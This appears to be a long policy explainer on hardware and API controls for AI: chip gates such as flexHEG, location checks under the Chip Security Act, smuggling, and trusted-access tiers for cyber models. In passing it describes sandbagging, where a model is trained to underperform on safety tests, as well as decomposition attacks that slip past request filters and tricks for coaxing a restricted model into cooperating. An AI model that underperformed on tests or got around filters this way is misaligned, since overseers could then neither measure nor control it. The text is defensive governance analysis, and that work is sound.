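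The rules could cap the computation used to train a model, require a licence only for jobs above a certain size, or encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved devices. They could also prevent a chip from operating unless it can confirm its location. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who devised the concept, suggests requiring safety tests whenever the training data includes biological sequences. Such a rule could catch a small training run on pathogen data that a count of operations would miss. It would work only as well as the tests, and Petrie and colleagues concede that developers might train a model to underperform on them, which nobody yet knows how to prevent reliably.

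Capping the size of a training run is hard because the guarantee processors have to add up work from thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a log to the data, with a separate entry for each chip. Chip A would then receive a log with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, keep the highest figure it has seen for each chip, and add these to get 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data chips exchange during training.

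A developer might try to hide earlier training by exporting a half-trained model and re-importing it as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's statement about where the data came from, or impose a delay. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait before outside data could enter, a developer would need ten successive runs and more than two years to reach a total of 10²⁷ operations.

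For rules about the kind of work, the developer would declare each mathematical operation, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of them to check whether the results matched. The guarantee processor could be much less powerful than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to reproduce the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

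The guarantee processor must also keep up with the traffic that passes through it. Ansari says the published literature has not addressed how much this would reduce performance, but Petrie and Aarne estimate part of the overhead. Encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, its fast connection to neighbouring chips, would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily and 5% to satisfy regulations. By that guess, developers would accept NVLink encryption only where regulations required it, unless dedicated circuits reduced the overhead.

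### Fixed sets

A fixed set allows a chip to communicate quickly only with an approved group of chips. Chips that train a large model together normally have to exchange data constantly, so this limit makes the chip much less useful in a bigger cluster. Ansari describes a proposal, originally from a US Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, to restrict traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100's NVLink connection can carry.

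The gate could slow the connection or encrypt the data sent over it. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's outgoing data with a temporary key and sends that key only to approved devices. An owner could still run a cable to unapproved chips, but those chips could not read the data. The guarantee processor could look up approved devices in a locally stored table, or it could request permission from an outside authority, which would then learn the layout of every cluster before work began.

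But developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, Ansari reports, and nobody has worked out what bandwidth limit would stop the largest training runs without disrupting legitimate scientific computing. A fixed set also wouldn't stop someone from training a dangerous model small enough to need only one approved group of chips.

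### Who holds the key

With embedded off-switches, the manufacturer wires the authority's public key permanently into the circuit. This prevents tampering with the key but also makes the choice of key-holder permanent for the life of the chip. A flexHEG stores its rules in firmware, and those rules can specify who may change them. Petrie and colleagues would allow the key-holder to be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An owner might want the gate to protect against theft, while rival governments might want joint control over very large training runs.

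In a quorum, an update takes effect only if at least *k* of *n* parties sign it. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust one number within an agreed range. Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block an update by withholding their signatures. For example, with five states, it takes three to block an update that needs three signatures, but only one to block an update that needs all five.

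The power to block approval matters more when permission expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If all five states had to sign each update, one of them could shut down every chip by doing nothing. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, would guard against this by always letting the owner return the chip to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. The key-holders could then not forbid anything those rules allow, even if it later proved dangerous.

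Davidad wants the key-holders to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so they can respond to an emergency. An owner could block new rules and keep computing unless the chip stopped whenever an update was late. So a ten-minute response requires permission that expires within minutes, and a brief network failure could then halt a data centre. Petrie prefers licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection. Davidad's design would also let a quorum change its own membership, so control of the gate could later pass from one government to many. The quorum could permanently give up the power to impose certain restrictions.

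The people affected by an AI agent could hold the key instead of a government or a company. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme model a licence whose renewal depends on them. Supporters and opponents each contribute money, and the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each would have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 would have 6² = 36. The agent would get its licence even though the opponent spent 36 units and the supporters only 20, but no vote can raise the safety ceiling on the licence. The model excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Someone must still sign the licence, and that person could ignore the result.

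### Readiness and prototypes

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. *Currently deployable* mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that *require R&D* are plausible but lack working prototypes, and there is no clear way to build *speculative* ones.

| Design | What it can restrict | Possible key-holder | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
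|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | Operations per chip | Manufacturer, with a regulator issuing licences | Firmware can reach the counters | Requires R&D (on-chip metering in general) |
| Embedded off-switches | Whether and how much a chip runs | Whoever holds the private key, including a group | Blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no protective boundary | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Amount and kind of work, cluster size, location, use of models | Owner, regulator or quorum of states | One processor and enclosure guard everything | Requires R&D |
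| Fixed set | Fast connections between chips | Whoever approves the group | Training methods that need little communication | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |

Ansari rates control by several parties as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory does not respond. Ansari gives a rating of near-term to licence checks that build on the security features already in commercial chips, but only where the checks do not have to withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

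The flexHEG team began an early proof of concept in 2024, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than 5,000 dollars per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype was taking high-resolution measurements of power use, which can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing but do not by themselves block that work.

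In November 2026, *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) gave a more complete demonstration of a gate, built on a Zynq-7020, a small chip that combines an ordinary processor with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In such a chip, the processor starts each job on the AI accelerator by writing twelve values, which specify where to find the data, where to put the result and how large the calculation is. Normally the accelerator doesn't check these values, so faulty or hostile software can change one or repeat an old job.

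With WADJET, a separate circuit board approves each job, encrypts its twelve values and a sequence number together, and adds a code that reveals any alteration. The gate checks the whole job, marks the sequence number as used, and only then passes the values to the accelerator. In a software simulation, a gate that checked each value separately released jobs that mixed values from two approved jobs, while WADJET's rule released none of them.

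On the physical chip running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the language model, which takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the part of the circuit that releases jobs behaves correctly for every possible input.

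WADJET therefore comes close to two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor: the processor has no other route to the accelerator, and the critical part of the gate is small enough to verify. It assumes the third, protection from tampering. El-Hadedy designed it to resist hostile software and excluded physical attacks. It also relies on trusted control of the chip's reset function, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of used approvals. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that wants to protect its own machines from compromised software, but not for a government that wants to restrict the owner of an exported chip, since the owner controls the power supply and can take the chip apart.

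## Can chip gates arrive in time, and would they hold?

Location verification is close to passing the US Congress, which puts it closer to becoming law than any other chip mechanism. It covers any method of confirming where an exported chip is. A location check alone does not stop a chip from working, so it is much weaker than offline licensing or a flexHEG, but its history gives some idea of how fast a chip control can arrive and how much of the original proposal remains after the legislative process.

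### The smuggling problem

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them matched Nvidia's H100 and could work together at 40% of full speed, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

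The true number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group, have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but Feldgoise says the answer depends greatly on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling goes undetected. If the known schemes had moved 50,000 chips (an invented figure), the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

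Few people now dispute that the smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories elsewhere make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it.

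### How a ping locates a chip

The leading method times a signal. A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km of the server. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 km. A careful regulator would use the larger figure, because an owner could send the signal through the air by radio or laser.

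The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby, but a slow reply could mean that the chip is abroad or that the network is congested.

The required reply time depends on geography. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,900 km away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Any time the chip spends computing its signature counts toward that limit. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. A round trip over that distance in fibre takes roughly a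 third of a millisecond.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied it from the chip, a computer near the landmark server could answer for a chip on another continent.

### CSET's comparison

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare this method with the alternatives. They cover five families of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

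The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is strong evidence about relative cost, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions and can't be used to predict how inventive real smugglers would be. Detecting a diverted chip also doesn't recover it. In Feldgoise's account, a failed check gives investigators a lead and forces smugglers to spend money on evasion, which may deter some of them, but nobody can know how many.

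CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings, which it believes have received too little attention.

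### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, also drafted a version that year as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (*HR-3447-119*). In July, senators planned to add the act to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Supporters of other bills often try to attach them to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

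Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the Act. As of 4 December, the combined text was still to come and the Act was not yet law.

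The most detailed recent version is a June 2026 amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported data-centre AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them to countries of concern. If Congress enacted that text in mid-December 2026, its deadlines would fall as follows.

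| Time after enactment | Latest date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Proposed regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Final rule, and the requirement for exported chips |
| 2 years | December 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 4 years | December 2030 | Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants one |

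These deadlines are looser than the original ones. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the bill at length but whose author disclaims legal expertise. That version also set the first assessment of stronger mechanisms at one year, after which Commerce had to require the ones it found appropriate, whereas the current version says it "may" do so.

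The term "chip security mechanism" is also broader than it sounds. A ping system qualifies, but so do periodic audits at the customer's site and periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip, if Commerce accepted an audit. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website was already this broad. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give the owner time to move incriminating equipment, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice.

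### Where the gate went

The June text excludes from its mandate the features that would turn a location check into an authorization gate. It does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The text also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The committee's version had a similar rule in March, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. These clauses do not forbid kill switches, and another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws.

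The bill includes only some of the check, which is one of the four parts of a gate. It controls no action, so a chip that fails verification in Shenzhen runs as fast as one that passes. It also has no default, so nothing happens to a chip that stops responding. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, but the June text makes this reporting requirement optional.

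The bill was mainly about location from the start, so Congress did not strip a licensing scheme out of it. But it still shows what lawmakers will support. They agreed almost unanimously on knowing where chips are, but were unwilling to order anything that could switch one off. The bill leaves a little room to go further, because the later assessments must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, but the clause on kill switches would also apply to whatever Commerce then required.

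The Act's basic requirement can take effect within a year because it relies on techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A true gate needs new hardware, and no law or contract has yet required anyone to start developing it. If a chip company started in December 2026, most of the benefit would arrive between mid-2032 and late 2034, based on CNAS's estimates of development and deployment times.

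### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

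Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines data from the servers with signal delays. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

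So the industry can track chips whose owners cooperate, but the association's word "untested" is still fair for owners who don't. A smuggler who buys chips through a reseller can decline to run the software, and someone then has to notice that those chips aren't reporting. CSET's proposal for one central body is meant to solve this problem, which remains if each customer only runs a tool for its own audits.

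### Does tracking make chips less secure?

In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that a ping system would create two new targets for attack, one of them inside the chip. Many AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that protects data even from the computer's own operating system and holds the keys that prove the chip's identity. Location verification would use those keys. CSET considered adding the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but cannot cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, which Dalton considers the least bad choice. He argues that giving the sealed area a path to the network would defeat its purpose.

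The other target is the network of landmark servers. CSET estimates that the world would need between 39 and 500 of them. Attackers could flood the servers with traffic until they stop responding, or interfere with signal delays. Smugglers could also keep chips in places where location estimates are too imprecise to show which country the chips are in.

Dalton's point about the sealed area is only partly convincing. An H100 can already sign statements about itself for someone outside to check, so signing a random number is not an entirely new kind of exposure. The chip could pass the signed reply to its host server, which has a network connection anyway. But any new code in the most sensitive part of a chip can contain mistakes, and the same firmware would run on hundreds of thousands of machines. The June amendment asks Commerce to prioritize reducing such risks when it develops stronger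 mechanisms, which is sensible but does not guarantee good code.

The harm from an attack on the landmark servers depends on what happens when a check fails. Under the current bill, a flood of traffic that knocked the servers offline for a day would at worst produce thousands of false reports. If the same check controlled a fail-closed gate, the attack could halt data centres on several continents. Dalton's article discusses such attacks in the context of tracking, but they are a stronger argument against gates.

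### Who would trust the chips?

A related worry among foreign buyers is that a tracking function could later become a kill switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, meaning a hidden way in. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers will find. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls.

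Nvidia's new requirement blurs that distinction. Fleet Intelligence is still software and does not switch anything off, but it will no longer be optional for a neocloud in Malaysia. A customer who accepts it must also trust that a later update will not add a restriction. This is hard to verify because the customer would need to inspect the firmware and confirm that the chip runs only that firmware, and Nvidia controls the signing key.

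In July 2026, China also objected to the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's government has obvious reasons to oppose tighter export controls whatever it thinks of tracking, so its objection is weak evidence of how friendly countries would react.

Friendly countries also complain that one state would hold all the power. Under the bill's June text, the US Commerce Secretary would choose the mechanisms and could vary them by region and company, keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and waive the whole scheme. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The bill gives importing countries no vote, although Commerce would have to consider their data privacy laws. The third party that CSET wants to run the servers would answer to a US agency.

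The bill's supporters offer importers easier access in return. Commerce must recommend whether to relax export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism, and the July 2025 draft referred to larger and faster shipments to partner countries. A government that mainly wants more chips may well accept a location check in exchange. It would have much more to lose from an authorization gate, since Washington could then shut down its hospitals and banks, along with its AI laboratories, in a trade dispute. Nobody has yet built a gate controlled by a quorum of states rather than by one government.

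### Physical tampering

If Congress ever required a gate that switches chips off, the chips' owners would have a reason to attack it. In its 2024 report, CNAS sorts the situations a gate might face into three tiers. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, the owner has little reason to cheat, and ordinary security features are enough. In a *covertly adversarial* one, the owner would cheat if nobody could tell. In an *openly adversarial* one, the owner would break the gate even if everyone found out.

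Tamper evidence is useful in the middle tier. A tamper-evident device doesn't have to survive an attack, only show signs of one, such as a broken seal or a damaged coating that the attacker cannot replace. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, requires tamper evidence at the second of its four security levels. Devices at the highest levels, where a flexHEG belongs, must also detect an intrusion and erase their secrets.

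Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chip. A cloud company in Singapore that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips may lose its supply if an inspector finds a broken seal, so a seal could deter it quite well. But no inspector will ever see a smuggled chip in an unmarked data centre, and its owner has already broken the law by having it. Only a gate that physically resists the attack, or destroys itself, makes any difference against that owner.

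How hard a gate is to break also depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip. The 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example needed 39,000 chips at full speed for a month. If defeating the gate took a skilled engineer one day per chip, the job would take 39,000 working days, or about 156 years at 250 days a year. A state could hire 300 engineers and finish in about six months, while a criminal group probably could not. If one successful attack yielded a key or a software flaw that worked on every chip, the attacker would need to succeed only once. A gate with unique keys in each chip can therefore be worth building even if a well-equipped laboratory can defeat it on any single chip. The June amendment calls for a similar estimate from Commerce of what it would cost to defeat each method *at scale*.

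### Training across distant sites

Fixed sets and other limits on cluster size work less well as developers learn to train models across distant sites. One technique lets each site train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before combining results with the other sites.

Start-ups had trained models with 10 billion parameters across continents, according to Ansari. A model that size takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a full copy over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 160 seconds. If a training step takes 5 seconds and the sites exchange copies after every step, the chips sit idle roughly 97% of the time. If they exchange copies every 500 steps, the idle time falls to about 6%.

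| | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing between exchanges | 5 seconds | 2,500 seconds |
| Each exchange | 160 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Share of time idle | 97% | 6% |

A model with a trillion parameters would need a hundred times as much data per exchange, but a government or large company could rent connections a hundred times as fast. The calculation leaves out the loss of quality that occurs when copies of the model train separately for too long and diverge. Anyone designing a gate around cluster size needs to know how well the technique works for the largest models.

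A location check does not depend on cluster size, but spreading training across many sites also helps smugglers hide their chips. A data centre with 40,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large power supply, whereas forty sites with 1,000 chips each look like ordinary business premises. The log that a flexHEG attaches to its data could still record the total work done across all forty sites, but only if every chip involved had a flexHEG.

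### Rented chips and chips made elsewhere

Chinese companies can avoid smuggling chips by renting them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would all pass a location check. The June amendment asks Commerce to study mechanisms that could reveal whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but its actual requirement covers only diversion. Faisal reports that another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, targets remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide. Those rules work by checking customers, so they depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

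American gates don't cover chips that another country designs and makes. The third measure, the MATCH Act, is meant to delay competition from such chips by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It gives partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already softened the bill to require US permission for servicing restricted machines in China instead of banning it outright.

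The Chip Security Act provides for the possibility that this effort might fail. Commerce would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive any of the Act's requirements if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips outside the scheme. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. If a mechanism drove buyers towards foreign chips, Commerce could therefore have grounds to abandon it.

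## How is access to dangerous model abilities staged, and were the stages ready in time?

A commercial AI model usually stays on the developer's servers, so users cannot take it into a laboratory and attack it, as the owner of a gated chip can. They send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), and the servers run the model and return its answers. The developer can therefore check the account, screen the request and the answer, keep a record, or withhold the answer. It can also change the rules for every user at once, so a new gate does not have to wait for old hardware to be replaced. Developers have no such control over open-weight models.

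### From staged release to trusted users

OpenAI staged the release of a model before it had an API. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. This gave researchers nine months to study misuse, but OpenAI couldn't reverse any stage, since anyone who downloaded a version could keep it and use it for anything.

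When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers. Developers joined a waitlist, and OpenAI chose whom to admit and could remove them later. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021, crediting better safeguards. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this approach its name. Under structured access, the model's developer lets people use it but limits what they can do with it and their ability to copy or modify it. This gives AI developers an option between publishing a model and withholding it.

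One set of rules for everyone works badly when attackers and defenders ask the same questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system that judges only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers, wherever it draws the line. Attackers can also invent a respectable reason for their request. Wybitul wants evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed employer.

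By April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) described a broad shift among AI developers from blanket restrictions towards identity-based controls. Trusted access programmes are the main result.

### From application to revocation

OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's security suite, which has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

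| Anthropic's tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

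When a small penetration testing company, which other firms hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, applies for Red Team Access, Anthropic first checks the company's legal name, address and registration number and verifies the identity of the person applying. An individual applying for Defense Access would show a physical passport or similar document and might have to take a live selfie.

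The company then has to explain its purpose and provide evidence for it. A testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. An attacker would find this evidence much harder to fake than a claim in a request. But it only shows that the company does this kind of work, not how it will use the model.

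High demand has pushed Anthropic's reviews of applications past the two-week target, but applicants that already qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait. Approval gives a company access to its tier only for work on its own systems. To work for clients, the company needs a separate approval for each service, and those clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model.

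The tier determines how much the classifiers block. A classifier is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that sorts requests or answers into categories such as "allowed" and "dangerous". OpenAI showed how its own tiers differ using a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building web pages. The standard GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a practice server to try it on, but refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack a live website and tested it on the practice server.

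Nothing in that last request showed that the user owned the website or had permission to attack it. OpenAI had vetted the user but had no way to authorise the particular attack. It acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which test their own organisation's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic's software cannot check that customers keep this promise.

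Approved accounts also need to be secure, because a thief with an approved user's password would get that user's access. Red Team customers have to declare that they use company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins, among other measures. Anthropic's console enforces some of the rules automatically. For example, a Red Team workspace stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys, the long passwords that programs use to log in. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September 2026.

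Anthropic also keeps records of members' activity so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations with an existing exemption may use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping these records, which leaves it with less evidence if one of them misuses its access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Both programmes fail closed in some respects. If a Red Team customer exceeds its 75 seats, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. Under the current Daybreak rules, the permissive behaviour stays off after approval until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user then also has to switch it on for a request. An employee who only wants help with a spreadsheet therefore gets the ordinary safeguards, in line with the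 principle of least privilege.

### Filters, refusals and separate models

A tier can change the filters around a model, the model's tendency to refuse, and which models an account may use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that helps separate these effects. The company collected advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and measured how often its models completed them.

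| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the system-level filters, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed almost no more of these requests, because OpenAI had also trained it to refuse them. As explained in the first section, such a refusal is a tendency, not a gate. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber by limiting which accounts may call it. This limit is a gate because the account check happens before the model receives the request, so the model has no part in the decision.

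The test measures willingness rather than skill. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, it expected the model to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Someone who tricked the ordinary model into cooperating could therefore get much of what the restricted one offers. OpenAI has since trained its specialised models for skill as well. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to OpenAI figures relayed in TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

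### Matching subjects to credentials

Wybitul proposes restricting access to a model's answers by topic. Classifiers would sort each answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only to users with the credentials required for that category. In a first version, most answers would need no credentials. Answers on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from an authorised representative there.

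The proposal is partly a response to decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. A person who wants to make a virus evade the immune system might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which is also a normal question for a biology student. A filter that looks only for dangerous requests would probably let it through. Wybitul's scheme would withhold the answers to these smaller questions too from anyone without credentials. But this works only if the restricted category is broad enough to include them, and a broad category also shuts out students and independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

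The classifier may also be less capable than the model it supervises, because developers keep it small to avoid slowing down every answer. Wybitul suggests building the check into the model. During training, a small module would learn the virology. The model would need that module to answer virology questions, and activating it would trigger the credential check. Researchers had tried the underlying technique, gradient routing, only on smaller models. The check would also fail if enough virology leaked into the rest of the model for it to answer without the module.

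The suggested first version would also let borderline answers continue and log them for review. This is easier on users but not fail-closed, and reviewing a borderline answer later helps little if it already gave someone the one piece of information they were missing.

A simpler form of staged access already exists in biology. Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous biological and chemical content for ordinary users, but under its safeguards plan the company can give some users models without those restrictions.

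### Rate limits need identities

OpenAI and Anthropic also sort API customers into usage tiers, with rate limits that rise as customers spend more. These tiers don't reflect any vetting, though they are easy to confuse with access tiers such as Red Team.

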